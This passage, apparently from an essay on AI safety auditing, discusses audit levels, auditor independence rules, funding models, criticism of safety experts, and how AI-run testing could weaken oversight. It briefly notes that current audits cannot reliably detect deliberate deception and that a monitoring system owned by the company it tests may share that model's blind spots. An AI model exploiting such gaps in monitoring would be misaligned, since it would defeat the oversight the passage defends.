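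Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whether a company's practices are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its promises. They describe four levels of audit and recommend the lowest for all advanced AI. At that level, auditors accept much of what the company tells them, and an audit takes several weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, and an audit costs $1 million or more. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, but nobody can yet carry them out reliably.

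They also propose rules to keep auditors independent, most of which they borrow from financial auditing:

| Possible source of bias | Proposed rule | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the audited company | Lead auditors own none directly, and other team members disclose theirs | Many experts own shares, and former staff of private companies cannot always sell quickly |
| The fee | Payment does not depend on the result | The auditor may still want the next contract |
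| Reliance on one client | A limit on each client's share of revenue, often 10 or 15 per cent in other fields | There are so few advanced AI companies that the limit might have to be higher |
| Moves between auditor and company | A waiting period in both directions | A long wait could exclude too many of the few qualified people |

The waiting period weakens professional control by making it harder to leave. A tester with no other employer needs to be able to make a move like Benton's from Anthropic to METR. Brundage and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise in which recent employees can do narrow technical work on an audit that somebody else leads.

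Deciding who should pay the auditors is harder. Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that did not depend on the companies they audit. Under six companies' December commitments to the White House, each company still engages its own auditor. The alternatives include a levy on the industry, a fund controlled by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurers would be useful for ordinary losses, but they have less reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt them anyway. A levy would come closest to the central pool that worked in Gujarat.

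Several people who wrote the proposal work for evaluators that could win this business, and two work for a company that insures AI. Occupations seeking recognition have long argued that the public needs their services, and sometimes they have been right. In this case, the evidence from Gujarat supports the main claim about payment, and it does not come from people who would benefit from the proposal.

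### Should anyone protect this group?

A licence controlled by colleagues and a ban on dismissal could produce experts who block useful products without answering for the consequences. Some critics already distrust the whole field. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of accusations after Coxon's resignation that people who warn about AI belong to a paid influence campaign. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the accusation for their own reasons, but agrees that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The critics could be right whatever their motives, so a better reply is to make the experts disclose their funding, let an outside body remove their accreditation, and limit their authority to what their tests found. Elected governments or accountable executives would still decide how much risk to accept.

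A closed community may also share blind spots. Ahmed and colleagues saw a risk of what Navaie calls an epistemic monoculture. Navaie also cites a 2025 warning by Williams that deference to high-status members could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas". A professional monopoly could make this worse, because established members would choose who joined them. Navaie proposes publishing enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the insiders. That would help with research papers, but companies keep much of the evidence for their release decisions confidential. The body that accredits safety experts would therefore need members from fields such as aviation, medicine and computer security, with access to the confidential evidence. Britain's actuaries had become inward-looking by 2005, and they lost the power to set their own technical standards as a result.

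The experts also disagree so widely that it can be hard to say whose judgment a law should protect. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was "correct" about the danger, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Bengio holds that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Much of this disagreement is about what to do, and technical training gives nobody special authority on that question. Some of it is about facts that no available test can establish, such as how a much more capable future system will behave.

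This is a strong argument against giving any one expert a veto over AI development, but a weaker one against protecting findings about a particular model. Ines and her five colleagues agree that the model completed 27 tasks, and they can describe exactly where they disagree about the other evidence. Doctors also disagree about difficult cases, and this isn't usually taken as a reason to let hospital managers choose the diagnosis. A shield could guarantee that the people deciding on the release see both opinions, without assuming that the dissenter is right.

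AI may undermine professional control more thoroughly than any of these critics have. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that professional licences certify human judgment because it is scarce, and that AI is making it plentiful. Licensing rules also have no category for work that a machine produced and a licensed person only signed. If AI systems can design tests, run them and write the report, companies will need fewer testers, and the scarcity that now gives safety staff some bargaining power will fade.

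The paper suggests several replacements for the traditional licence. A credential could cover a specific way of working with AI, or make its holders strictly liable for any AI-produced result they sign. Auditors could also certify the whole process, including the AI's part. Strict liability would discourage careless signatures, but no individual could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and frightened testers might refuse to sign anything.

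Plentiful judgment may still not be independent. If the testing system belongs to the company under test, the company can retrain it, limit what it examines or replace it, and no law against retaliation would prevent this. The system may also share weaknesses with the model it checks, especially if the company built both in the same way. Someone outside the company would have to choose the testing system, control its settings and repeat a sample of its work by other means. That person would need less time for routine testing than Ines does now, but just as much protection from her employer.
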